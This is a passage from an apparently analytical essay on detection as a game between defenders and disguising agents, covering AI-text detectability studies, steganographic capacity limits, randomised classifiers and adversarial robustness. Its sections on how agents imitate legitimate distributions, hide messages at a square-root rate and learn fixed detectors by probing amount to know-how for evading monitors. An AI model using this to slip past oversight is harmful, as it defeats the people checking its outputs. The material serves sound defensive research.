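This all assumes that the texts are independent. Suppose the 100 texts come in groups of ten, and in each group either every text has the feature or none does. The batch then provides no more evidence than ten independent texts, and accuracy drops to 63%. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for dependent items, in which the number of items required increases with group size and the strength of the dependence.

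A subtler failure comes from differences between people. Suppose a fifth of human writers use the feature in 50% of their texts and the rest use it in 62.5%, so the average is still 60%. With 400 texts per writer, the detector flags nearly all of that fifth, and its false positive rate is about 20%. Collecting more text makes these false alarms more certain. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, proves the general rule for single documents. If a share s of legitimate writers each lie within distance d of the generator, a detector that catches a share c of generated text has an average false positive rate of at least s × (c − d). One remedy Garland suggests is to compare a student's submission with their earlier work.

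The reply also assumes that both distributions stay fixed. If the generator adapts to use the feature in 59% of its texts, the distance between them falls to 0.01, and the detector needs about 10,000 texts to get back to 84% accuracy. At 60%, no number of texts is enough, and the detector has to find another feature.

An agent that can't match the legitimate distribution exactly can still limit how much it departs from it. In steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, a sender who wants to avoid near-certain discovery over n images can hide an amount proportional only to √n, according to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023). *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a file four times as large, which can hold only twice the message at the same risk. Similarly, in the text example, a generator that keeps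 the detector at 84% accuracy can omit the feature from 10 more texts than a human would in a set of 100, but only 20 more in a set of 400. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) describes an exception, in which a sender who has a model of the ordinary distribution can hide an amount proportional to the amount of material.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that how much text a detector gets depends on the application. It may have years of posts from an account but only one essay from an applicant. A longer essay can't make the best detector worse, but Schnell notes that the error need not approach zero unless the two sources keep differing as the text goes on.

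### What the agent must still achieve

An agent usually wants something besides passing as legitimate, which limits the distributions it can copy while still getting what it wants. Against the website's equilibrium detector, which flags fast visitors half the time, the price-copying program gains 2 per visit at the medium rate. If it copied legitimate users exactly, it would gain an average of 0.72 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.28 per visit. No detector could then distinguish it from legitimate users by speed, but it would gain over a third less because those users are mostly slow.

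If the agent's task forces it to do something with probability a, and legitimate users do it with probability b, it follows from the definition of total variation distance (TV) that TV is at least a − b. The table applies this bound to the website, where 10% of legitimate users are fast.

| What the crawl requires | Smallest possible distance | Accuracy the detector can reach at equal odds |
|---|---|---|
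| always fast | 0.90 | 95% |
| fast on half of visits | 0.40 | 70% |
| no particular speed | 0 | 50% |

The detector's loss still differs from its accuracy when agents and legitimate users are equally likely. At the equilibrium, the agent acts at the medium rate three quarters of the time and at the fast rate otherwise, so its distance from legitimate users is 0.72. A detector that flagged both rates would be right 86% of the time at equal odds. The equilibrium detector catches only 12.5% of agents because it also has to limit false alarms.

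Some tasks constrain the agent much more than others. A spam message has to carry an offer and some way to take it up, which few messages between friends do. A malicious program has to run and do its damage, so a detector can look for the damage and ignore the style of the code. But an essay that a student hands in as original work only has to be decent, and honest students write decent essays too. Garland expects the overlap to be greatest for narrow assignments, such as a 500-word summary of a set article, and smaller when students have to relate a theory to their own experience.

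### A Turing test with a quality requirement

Alan Turing's 1950 test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. *Dual Turing Test* (Messina, 2025) turns it into a test of the judge and adds a quality requirement. In each of N rounds, a person and a machine answer the same prompt, and the judge sees both replies in random order and has to pick out the machine's. A function Q scores each reply's quality, including its accuracy, relevance, fluency and emotional depth. Both replies must score at least τ, and their scores may differ by no more than δ. The machine chooses the permitted replies that minimise the judge's accuracy, and the judge chooses the rule with the highest worst-case accuracy.

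Messina states that if this worst-case accuracy is at least some target α, for example 0.70, the judge is guaranteed to do at least that well against any permitted machine. This is true by definition, but the guarantee depends on the worst-case accuracy reaching 0.70, and the proposal contains no proof or experiment showing that it does.

With the permitted set as Messina defines it, the judge can't always beat chance. The human's own reply meets the quality threshold and differs from itself by zero, so a machine that gave the same reply would satisfy both constraints. The judge would see two identical texts and be right half the time on average. The judge would do no better if the machine couldn't see the human's reply but drew its own from the same distribution. The guarantee therefore depends on machines being unable to write as people do, which is what is in dispute. Messina acknowledges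 that the bound assumes complete knowledge of the machine's options.

The quality requirement is a weak constraint because the people in the test meet it too. It only stops the agent from giving bad replies, whereas a crawler that has to be fast can't copy most of what legitimate users do. Some of the suggested prompts even make the agent and the people give the same reply. For example, the first phase of the test includes multiplying 137 by 46, and anyone who gives only the correct answer gives an identical reply.

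In the second half of the proposal, a developer trains its own model with a penalty for replies that would be hard to detect. This could make that model easier to recognise, but it does nothing about an agent whose developer doesn't take part.

### How distinguishable generated text is now

Nobody can directly calculate the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text, but any detector gives a lower bound on it. TV is at least the share of generated text that the detector catches minus its false positive rate. Garland points out that a detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, since the detector may just be bad.

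Three studies report such failures. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people made 2,318 judgments about news texts and couldn't tell machine writing from human writing, though trained detectors do well on news. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a freely available detector caught 36% of a set of non-English machine texts, while Pangram 4, a commercial detector, caught 71% of the same set. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh and found one that flagged 81.4% of human passages. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.292. Reversing its scores gives an area of 0.708, which by the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues implies a distance of at least 0.24, so the scores reflected a real difference but in the wrong direction.

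The strongest current evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models a single document and a simple prompt, with no web access or reference texts, and compared their answers with those of trained detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. For text like this, the distance is therefore at least about 0.97 for single documents, which averaged 751 words.

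Progress in language models has so far helped detection. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 could also identify which company's model had generated a text, and was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Imitating a particular person was still hard for models in 2025. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models tried to write in the style of everyday authors, and the detector GPTZero classified fewer than 55% of the results as human, and often fewer than 20%.

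None of this refutes the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues, which concerns what would happen if the distance became small. It does count against the forecast that better models would soon make the distance small. Training a language model to be helpful, accurate and polite does not require it to reproduce the full range of human writing, which is the generator's only objective in the minimax problem.

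Detection is less accurate when people and machines share the work. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Carbon's accuracy fell to 79% on the smaller sample, although some of those texts had only about 2% of their words changed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay as AI, but their false positive rates were much higher when a "mixed" label also counted as a flag. Desai and colleagues tested language models on news articles published after all of those models were released. The leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human. Some of these flags may be correct detections of newer models, since nobody could verify who wrote the articles, and human style may also be drifting towards that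 of machines.

Most of these tests also use text generated with no attempt to evade detection. Geng and Poibeau (2025) observe in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers usually test detectors on only a subset of the text that models can produce. A minimax model concerns the rest, where detectors do much worse. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), an audit of detectors on research abstracts, fewer than 4% of machine rewrites remained detectable after further processing to make them pass as human. The same detectors flagged a large share of human abstracts that a model had only lightly edited. An agent rewriting an abstract is almost as free as one writing an essay, because it only has to report the same findings in plausible academic prose.

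## The assumption that the agent's gain is the defender's loss

The zero-sum premise is that, for every rule the detector might use and every behaviour the agent might choose, the agent gains exactly what the detector loses. Hardly any real contest fits that description. Spammers want sales and people who run price-copying programs want prices, and neither group would mind if the defender lost nothing. But the minimax solution still applies in many contests that depart from the premise.

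### A weaker condition

Write L(x, y) for the detector's loss and U(x, y) for the agent's payoff when the detector uses strategy x and the agent uses strategy y. In a zero-sum game U and L are equal. Suppose instead only that, for some positive number k,

k·U(x, y) − L(x, y) = −d(x) − e(y).

The left side is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, since the detector's payoff is −L. On the right, d depends only on what the detector does and e only on what the agent does. A game that meets this condition is almost zero-sum. To see why it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, rearrange the equation:

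k·U(x, y) + d(x) = L(x, y) − e(y).

Let Z(x, y) denote this common quantity. The detector cannot affect e(y), so whatever the agent does, the x that minimises L also minimises Z. The agent cannot affect d(x), and k is positive, so whatever the detector does, the y that maximises U also maximises Z. The game therefore has the same best responses and equilibria as a zero-sum game in which the agent gains Z and the detector loses it.

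Heyman and Gupta (2019) prove this result in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, noting that it is usually stated without proof and that they couldn't find one in print. They also give a fast way to check the condition, which requires that changing the detector's rule change the weighted sum by the same amount whatever the agent is doing. One such comparison fixes k, and the rest of the table can then be checked against that value. On a desktop computer, their program took 3.6 seconds on average for games with 10,000 options on each side. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) lists several wider classes that extend the idea of a zero-sum game.

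In detection, d is usually the loss from false alarms and e is the agent's own effort. The factor k accounts for a difference in scale, such as when each stolen dollar costs a bank two dollars. The minimax formulation still holds with all three terms, but they change what each side receives.

Suppose going fast on the example website requires extra servers, which cost the agent 1 per visit whether or not the visit passes. The detector now needs to flag fast visitors only a quarter of the time to make fast no better than medium, since 4 × 0.75 − 1 = 2. The agent still goes at the medium rate three quarters of the time and fast otherwise. At this equilibrium the agent nets 2 and the detector loses 2.5. The equivalent zero-sum game has a value of 2.25, which matches neither the agent's gain nor the detector's loss.

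It isn't a bound on the detector's loss either. If the agent went fast every time, wasting money on servers, the detector would lose 3 from the visits that pass and 0.25 from false alarms, or 3.25 in all. The equivalence preserves the equilibria, but a guarantee about Z is a guarantee about L only if e is zero. A defender who wants a bound that holds for any agent has to enter only its own losses in the table, not the agent's costs. The defender then flags fast visitors half the time, as before, and loses at most 2.5.

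The two sides can still share an interest when their game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) counts the prisoner's dilemma among such games, although both prisoners would be better off if both stayed silent. Similarly, a spammer and a mail provider might both prefer a world with less disguise and fewer false alarms. Neither can bring this about by changing only its own strategy, so the equilibrium doesn't reflect their shared interest.

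### Agents that keep what they took

The game of Dritsoula and colleagues is almost zero-sum and has a solution simple enough to write down. Write R(v) for the reward that the agent keeps from behaviour v, and c for the fixed penalty it pays if the detector flags it. The payoffs are

- agent's payoff = R(v) − c if flagged, and R(v) if not
- detector's loss = agent's payoff + [(1 − p)/p] × a × false positive rate

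where p is the probability that a visitor is an agent and a is the loss from one false alarm. Subtracting the detector's loss from the agent's payoff leaves only the false-alarm term, which depends on the rule alone, so the condition holds with k = 1. It still holds if the behaviour does the defender damage D(v) that differs from R(v). The agent does this damage whether or not the detector flags it, so the difference D(v) − R(v) depends only on the agent's choice and goes into e.

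With n possible behaviours there are 2ⁿ rules, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the detector loses nothing by using only n + 1 of them. These are threshold rules, which flag every behaviour whose reward to the agent reaches some level. At equilibrium the detector usually draws the threshold at random, because every behaviour the agent uses must give it the same payoff, or it would drop the worse ones. If one of these behaviours is worth 2 more than another, its expected penalty must also be 2 higher, so its probability of being flagged must be 2/c higher. A random threshold achieves this if the chance that it falls between two neighbouring rewards equals their difference divided by c.

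The agent's mixture must leave the detector indifferent about flagging any behaviour that it flags only some of the time. For each such behaviour, the expected loss that flagging prevents must equal the expected loss from false alarms. The prevented loss is c times the probability that the agent uses the behaviour, and the false-alarm loss is proportional to how often legitimate users use it. The agent therefore uses these behaviours in the same proportions as legitimate users do.

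Suppose the website discovers copying only afterwards, so that the agent keeps its 1, 2 or 4, and that being caught costs it 5 in banned accounts. The detector saves the same 5. At equilibrium:

- The detector flags only fast visitors with probability 0.4, medium and fast visitors with probability 0.2, and nobody with probability 0.4. In total it flags fast visitors 60% of the time and medium ones 20% of the time. The agent's average payoff is then 4 − 3 = 1 at the fast rate, 2 − 1 = 1 at the medium rate and 1 at the slow rate.
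- The agent is fast with probability 0.20, medium with 0.36 and slow with 0.44. The ratio of medium to fast, 36 to 20, matches the 18 to 10 among legitimate users. At the slow rate the imitation ends, because the detector never flags slow visitors and the agent simply puts its remaining probability there.

The detector loses 1 to the agent and 0.96 to false alarms. In a model with more behaviours, the agent may never use some at the low end, so it imitates legitimate users only where doing so benefits it. Increasing the penalty for false alarms raises the thresholds, and the agent's payoff rises or stays the same.

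These payoffs fit only if the detector gains as much from the penalty as the agent loses. For a malicious app, Dritsoula and colleagues take the penalty to be the advertising income the app loses when the store removes it. The store gains a similar amount, because a legitimate app can take over the advertising space. A publisher of fake news likewise profits at once and loses credibility later. The model doesn't fit spam. It also doesn't fit tax audits, because the fine usually depends on how much the taxpayer concealed, so the penalty isn't constant.

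These two failures matter less to the zero-sum premise than they seem to. A fine of any size passes from the cheat to the tax office, so their payoffs are still opposed. (Fines may also deter cheating, which is a separate problem for zero-sum models.) But the solution no longer takes its simple form when the penalty varies. On the original website, where the detector stops a flagged visit from gaining anything, flagging saves 4 at the fast rate but only 2 at the medium rate. The agent's mix there is 75% medium to 25% fast, which doesn't match the proportions of legitimate users.

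*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends the model to cover such cases. Each behaviour can have any payoff if it passes and any other payoff if the detector flags it, so the model covers spam and bank fraud. The defender can also be unsure which of several types of attacker it faces, each with its own payoffs, if it can assign each type a probability. Adding the false-alarm term to the attacker's payoff again gives an equivalent zero-sum game. The attacker's gain can be a fraction of the defender's loss, as when a bank has to reimburse a customer and also pay higher insurance fees. But each type of attacker must still rank behaviours and outcomes in order of the harm they do.

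### When damage and gain come apart

That last requirement can fail on the website. Suppose the defender now loses 6 when a medium-rate session passes, perhaps because the session ties up a database at busy times, while the agent still gains only 2. When slow and fast sessions pass, the defender still loses 1 and 4 respectively, the same as the agent gains.

No choice of k makes this game almost zero-sum. The condition requires a change of rule to have the same effect on the weighted sum whatever the agent does. If the new rule flags fast visitors, a fast agent loses 4 and the defender's loss falls by 4, so k has to be 1. If the new rule flags medium visitors, a medium agent loses 2 and the defender's loss falls by 6, so k has to be 3. If the defender's loss were three times the agent's gain in every session, k = 3 would work throughout. If the damage occurred even when the detector flagged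 the session, as in the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, it would belong in e. This game fails the condition because detection prevents damage that is not proportional to the agent's gain.

The defender can still build a zero-sum game from its own damages, as though the agent wanted to cause them. As before, it picks a cap on the average damage and finds the flagging probabilities that enforce it with the smallest loss from false alarms. The best cap is 1. To meet it, the detector must flag medium visitors five times in six, which cuts their average damage from 6 to 1, and fast visitors three times in four, which cuts theirs from 4 to 1. False alarms add 1.8 × 5/6 + 1 × 3/4 = 2.25, so the defender's average loss is at most 3.25, whatever the agent wants.

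A defender who knows what the agent wants can do better. The agent gains 2 at the medium rate and 4 at the fast rate, so the defender can get it to choose the fast rate, which now does less damage. If the detector flags fast visitors 49% of the time and nobody else, the agent gains 4 × 0.51 = 2.04 at the fast rate and 2 at the medium rate. It chooses the fast rate, and the defender loses 2.04 plus 0.49 in false alarms, or about 2.5.

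A 5% error in estimating the agent's gain is enough to change this result. If a medium session is worth 2.1 to the agent instead of 2, the agent goes at the medium rate, every session passes, and the defender loses 6 plus 0.49, or about 6.5.

A compromise between the two designs suits a defender who is confident only that a medium session is worth less than 3 to the agent. The detector flags medium visitors two times in three and fast visitors three times in four. The agent then gains less than 1 at the medium rate and exactly 1 at the slow or fast rate, so it chooses slow or fast and does damage of 1 in either case.

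| Design | Medium flagged | Fast flagged | False positive rate | Loss if the agent's medium gain is 2 | Loss if the agent goes medium anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, using the defender's damages | 83% | 75% | 22.5% | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Using the agent's exact gains | 0 | 49% | 4.9% | about 2.5 | about 6.5 |
| Allowing for a medium gain of up to 3 | 67% | 75% | 19.5% | 2.95 | 3.95 |

Raising the ceiling in the last row from 3 to 6 restores the zero-sum design. Legitimate users bear much of the difference between the first two rows, because they are more than four times as likely to trigger a false alarm when the defender assumes the worst case.

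A fourth option, the worst of the four and easy to choose by accident, is to minimise the agent's gain. A defender who assumes the game is zero-sum might do this, because in a true zero-sum game it is the same as minimising the defender's own loss. Here the detector would bring the agent's gain to 0 by flagging everyone, and the defender would lose 10.

### The charge of pessimism

Researchers who model detection have long complained that zero-sum models assume too hostile an opponent. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, point out that a mail provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives, while a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, and these aims are not exact opposites. A defender who uses a minimax strategy prepares for attacks that the fraudster has no reason to make, and may get a worse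 result because of it.

Dritsoula and colleagues also call worst-case models "too pessimistic" and present their own non-zero-sum game as a realistic alternative. But their game is equivalent to a zero-sum one, and their detector's equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy. They recommend it for that reason, since it limits the damage from an attacker who follows a crude script. Their complaint is better aimed at worst-case models that leave out what the agent gains from each behaviour, and it doesn't count against minimax reasoning itself.

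*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when their training assumes too hostile an opponent. The usual worst-case training assumes an opponent who profits from any wrong label, but real opponents often gain more from some errors than from others. Someone who tampers with road signs, for example, gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from confusing two signs that mean nearly the same thing. On CIFAR-10, a network with worst-case training labelled 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network. Training against an opponent who wanted one particular wrong label for each class gave accuracy against that same opponent at least 6 points higher on average than worst-case training did, and up to 10 points higher for the opponents who were easiest to resist.

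They then tried a version of the training that assumed less about the opponent, only that it wanted the network to label an animal as a vehicle or the reverse (CIFAR-10 contains images of both). The table gives the percentage of images that the same type of network labelled correctly.

| Training | No attack | Opponent who wants to cross between animals and vehicles | Opponent who wants any error |
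|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes any error is worth causing | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Assumes only crossings are worth causing | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |

The narrower training gains 6 points if its assumption about the opponent is correct and loses 12 if it is wrong. Against these two opponents, it is better on average only if the chance of meeting the one that violates the assumption is below about a third. Under the opposite assumption, that the opponent wanted to keep animals classified as animals and vehicles as vehicles, the gain was 3 points and the loss 5. Most of the damaging attacks on this collection are already of that kind, so ruling out the others helps little.

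Ehrenberg and colleagues also show that worst-case training is mathematically the same as training against the most harmful of all possible motives. This is the best reply to the objection that the zero-sum assumption is too pessimistic. A defender who solves the zero-sum game need not believe that the agent is malicious. The defender may not know what the agent wants, and the solution covers every possible motive. More generally, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a player can find its safest strategy from its own payoffs alone, but needs the other side's payoffs too to find a Nash equilibrium.

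Those payoffs can be hard to get. As an alternative, Brückner and colleagues propose computing a Nash equilibrium between a spam filter and the people who send mail. They say the two sides can reasonably be expected to play this equilibrium only if they act at the same time, know each other's costs in full, act rationally, and have only one equilibrium. If there are several and the two sides pick different ones, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either. Brückner and colleagues also tried to estimate the number in their model that sets how much it costs senders to change their messages. They trained on the 2,000 oldest emails in each collection and tested on the next 2,000. The number made almost no difference to performance on the test emails, though it mattered a good deal on later ones. They concluded that it was difficult to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or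 other knowledge of the senders, and used fixed values instead.

Even when the defender can compute an equilibrium, it may have little reason to play it. If the agent can't see the rule before it acts, the version of the website game where medium sessions cost 6 has one equilibrium. In it, the detector flags medium visitors half the time and fast visitors three quarters of the time, and loses 3.25 on average. The zero-sum design guarantees a loss of no more than 3.25 whatever the agent does, but the equilibrium rule loses 4.65 if the agent always goes at the medium rate. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote, wrote of games in which both sides do as well with safe play as in equilibrium that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". In this game, safe play does as well as equilibrium for the detector but not for the agent,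 which can't guarantee itself anything against a rule that flags everyone.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven go further and construct games in which two players who both play safe do better than two who play an equilibrium. That result is little help to a defender, because an agent that knows the defender's rule will respond to it and has no reason to play safe. For a detector, the case for the zero-sum design rests on the defender not knowing the agent's gains, and it weakens as the defender learns more. On the website, designing for the agent's exact gains reduces the defender's loss by 0.75 when the estimate is right and increases it by 3.25 when the estimate is wrong, so it reduces the average loss only if the chance of error is below about 19%. The compromise that allows for a medium gain of up to 3 reduces the loss by 0.30 or increases it by 0.70, so it reduces the average loss as long as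 that chance is below 30%.

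## Who moves first, and why detectors randomise

With fixed rules and fixed rates, the website's detector loses 3 if the agent responds to its rule. If the detector can respond to the agent's rate instead, it loses at most 1.8, the loss from false alarms when it flags medium visitors. In a zero-sum game, neither side does better by going first. Where interests are only partly opposed, going first can help, as it did for the defender who steered the agent towards the fast rate. The order depends on who can observe whom. A spammer who sends a million messages before meeting an updated filter has moved first, while a crawler that tries several speeds to see which ones get blocked has moved second.

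Agents can often arrange to move second. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn to predict that classifier from a record of its decisions. The attacker applies the defender's learning method to those decisions. Some rule in the defender's set fits them perfectly, so with enough data the method gets as close to that rule as the attacker likes. On the website, three visits at three speeds reveal any fixed rule, so a defender with a fixed rule should expect to lose 3.

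### Known odds and a hidden draw

If the detector flags fast visitors with probability 1/2, the loss is 2.5 no matter who moves first. The agent can learn that probability by probing, but all it learns is that the fast and medium rates are equally good for it.

The agent must choose its speed before the coin lands, and the detector must toss again for each visit. If the detector instead tosses once and keeps the same rule for a year, the agent can learn the rule from one fast visit. If the rule flags nobody, the agent goes fast and the detector loses 4. If it flags fast visitors, the agent goes at the medium rate and the detector loses 3. The average loss is 3.5, which is worse than the 3 the detector would lose by always flagging fast visitors.

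*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares drawing classifiers at random with using a single one, in settings such as loan applications, where people change how they present themselves to get a favourable decision. The lender publishes a set of classifiers with their probabilities, then draws a new one for each decision without revealing it in advance. The best mixture can't be worse than the best single classifier, because using one classifier with probability 1 is also a mixture, and it can be better. In one constructed example, the best single rule gets 43% of cases wrong and an even mixture of two rules gets 34% wrong, because many applicants who would make the effort to satisfy one rule for certain won't make the same effort for a 50% chance.

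When applicants act alone, keeping a single classifier secret can work even better than randomising. Geary and Gouk find that secrecy loses this advantage once applicants pool a few observations, but randomising still helps. With decision trees on real data, an even mixture of two trees beat the best single tree only when gaming the system was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little.

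### Infinitely many speeds

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many options, but a visitor can send requests at any rate. Glicksberg's 1952 theorem extends the result to games with infinitely many options, provided both sets of options are compact and the payoff is continuous. A compact set of numbers is bounded and contains its limits, so a sequence of better and better options can't grow without bound or approach a point that isn't an option. Continuity means that a tiny change in either side's choice changes the payoff only slightly.

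*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) discusses two classic games that break these conditions. In Abraham Wald's 1945 game, two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. The options have no upper limit, so whatever probabilities one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. The player who goes second therefore has a decisive advantage, even when both sides randomise.

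Sion and Wolfe's 1957 game has compact sets of options, but its payoff jumps because a tiny amount of extra force can turn a defeat into a win. Two commanders, Blue and Red, each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and Red already has an extra half unit at the second. The larger force wins each battlefield. Blue gains 1 for each battlefield won, loses 1 for each defeat and gets 0 for a tie, plus a single fixed bonus of 1 to offset Red's advantage. Even when both sides can randomise, Blue can guarantee an average of only 1/3, while Red cannot hold Blue's average below 3/7.

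The payoff also jumps when a detector uses a speed limit, because a visitor just under the limit passes and one just over it doesn't. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees that the game has a value if the payoff at every jump takes the higher of the neighbouring values, or if it always takes the lower. A speed limit meets this condition if visitors at exactly the limit always pass, or if the detector always flags them. Sion and Wolfe's game fails the condition because a tie counts as halfway between a win and a defeat, but it would have a value if every tie went to the same commander.

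Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players can use a looser kind of probability, which can put all its weight "just under" a number without putting any on a particular number below it. In Sion and Wolfe's game, the result then depends on how closely each side can approach one half. Blue averages 0.4 if both can get equally close, and 1/3 if Red can get closer. Computers record speeds to a limited number of digits, so a real detection game is finite and has a value. But in a game like Sion and Wolfe's, that value would depend on which side has finer control.

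### Classifiers with no stable fixed rule

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) starts from the worst-case game that Mądry and colleagues made standard, in which the attacker can shift every input by up to a set distance. The paper adds a small penalty for the attacker, either for each input it moves or for how far it moves them. It proves that this game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which the classifier and the attack are both fixed.

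Suppose the classifier separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. An attacker penalised for changes alters only the pictures it can push across the boundary, so it moves every cat near the boundary to the dog side. The strip on the cat side now contains only a few dogs that the classifier was already mislabelling. The defender's best response is to label the strip "dog", and the old attack is then no longer optimal. As in the website example, one side can always do better by switching, and the defender's loss is strictly larger when the attacker moves second.

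Pinot and colleagues also prove that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier. The mixture combines that classifier with the best response to its optimal attack, and the original classifier must have enough weight. An attack that works on one of the two tends to fail on the other. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, such a mixture classified 55% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a single network with worst-case training. On unaltered images, the mixture scored 80% and the single network 83%. The 55% applies to one type of attack, and Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no guarantee against better ones.

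They left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, answer this for an attacker that faces no penalty. In their introductory example, half the inputs are at 0 and belong to the first class. The rest belong to the second class, half of them at −1 and half at 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One assigns only inputs on the far left to the second class, and the other assigns only those on the far right to it.

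Under attack, either classifier alone gets every input wrong. A coin toss between them gets three quarters wrong, because an input that starts at 0 has to move left or right and fools only one of the two. An attacker that tosses its own coin between left and right can force the same three quarters, even if the defender knows the odds and chooses second. (Giving every input the same label would get only half wrong, so the example works only if the defender is limited to those two classifiers.)

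The general theorem applies when the loss is bounded and its jumps meet a condition like the one in Glicksberg's theorem. The lowest loss a randomised classifier can achieve under attack then equals the highest loss an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. The proof uses the fact that the data distributions an attacker can produce with limited moves form a compact set. The attacker always has an optimal plan, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to its optimum unless its set of classifiers is finite or meets further conditions.

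In practice, Meunier and colleagues gained little from randomising. Their mixtures of networks beat standard worst-case training on CIFAR-10 by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

### An attacker that moves for free

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) does find a pure equilibrium. Its classifier adds up weighted features, the attacker can shift each feature by a limited amount without penalty, and the payoff is the hinge loss rather than the number of errors.

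Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. At equilibrium the attacker shifts it by 0.01, which brings the average to zero in both classes. The feature no longer helps to tell the classes apart, so the classifier gives it no weight. Neither side can then gain by changing only its choice.

Balcan and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Pinot's to the attacker's behaviour, since their attacker alters inputs even when this doesn't change the classifier's answer. In the shifted-feature example, once the classifier ignores the feature, shifting it gains the attacker nothing, so an attacker that faced even a small penalty for shifting it would stop. The feature would become informative again, the classifier would start to use it, and the attacker would go back to shifting it. Pinot and colleagues likewise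 note that their game can have a pure equilibrium if there is no penalty. In that equilibrium, the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, including inputs that can't reach it.

Whether randomising helps also depends on the loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that fixed classifiers do as well as randomised ones if the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex, because averaging the weights of two classifiers gives a loss no higher than the average loss from choosing between them by coin toss. The hinge loss is convex in the classifier's weights, but the number of errors isn't. The website's detector can only flag or pass a visitor, so it has no intermediate action that could replace randomising. Even where a pure equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. In the game of Balcan and colleagues, for example, the usual alternating method can fail to find it.

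### Generators that fall short

The game between generator and discriminator has an equilibrium if the generator can copy the real distribution exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove that otherwise it may have none. In their main example, the real data follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the generator produces a narrower bell curve that it can move left or right but can't make wide enough to match.

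Suppose the real data are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator's output can have a standard deviation of at most 1. The generator gets closest by centring its output on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal discriminator then gives a value of 0 a 33% chance of being real and a value of 3 a 94% chance, because the real data are more spread out. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can do much better by moving its output away from zero. The discriminator would then learn to give values on that side a lower chance of being real, and the generator would have to move again.

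A poor match doesn't always prevent an equilibrium. Some versions of the game have one when the generator's curve is too wide rather than too narrow, because the discriminator then favours values near zero and the generator is already as close to zero as it can get. The proofs also consider only one generator against one discriminator, with no randomising among several of either.

Farnia and Ozdaglar looked for the same problem in practice. They trained three standard designs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, then froze each discriminator and continued training the generator. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score, but in all six cases the score improved rapidly while the images deteriorated. A defender who deploys a discriminator unchanged after training therefore gives the generator the second move, and the generator may be able to fool it without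 producing realistic images.

### How much randomising gains

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an exact condition for when randomising between two classifiers beats using either alone. The share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier, but not both at once, must be larger than the difference between their error rates under attack. For example, if one gets 40% of inputs wrong under attack and the other 50%, more than 10% of inputs must be of this kind.

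Vorobeychik and Li find that whether the defender should randomise depends on the type of attack. In a targeted attack, such as an email written to deceive one employee, the attacker crafts an input that is certain to fool one of two classifiers. The defender should then choose between the classifiers at random with equal probability, however accurate each one is. When attacks are indiscriminate, as spam often is, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier.

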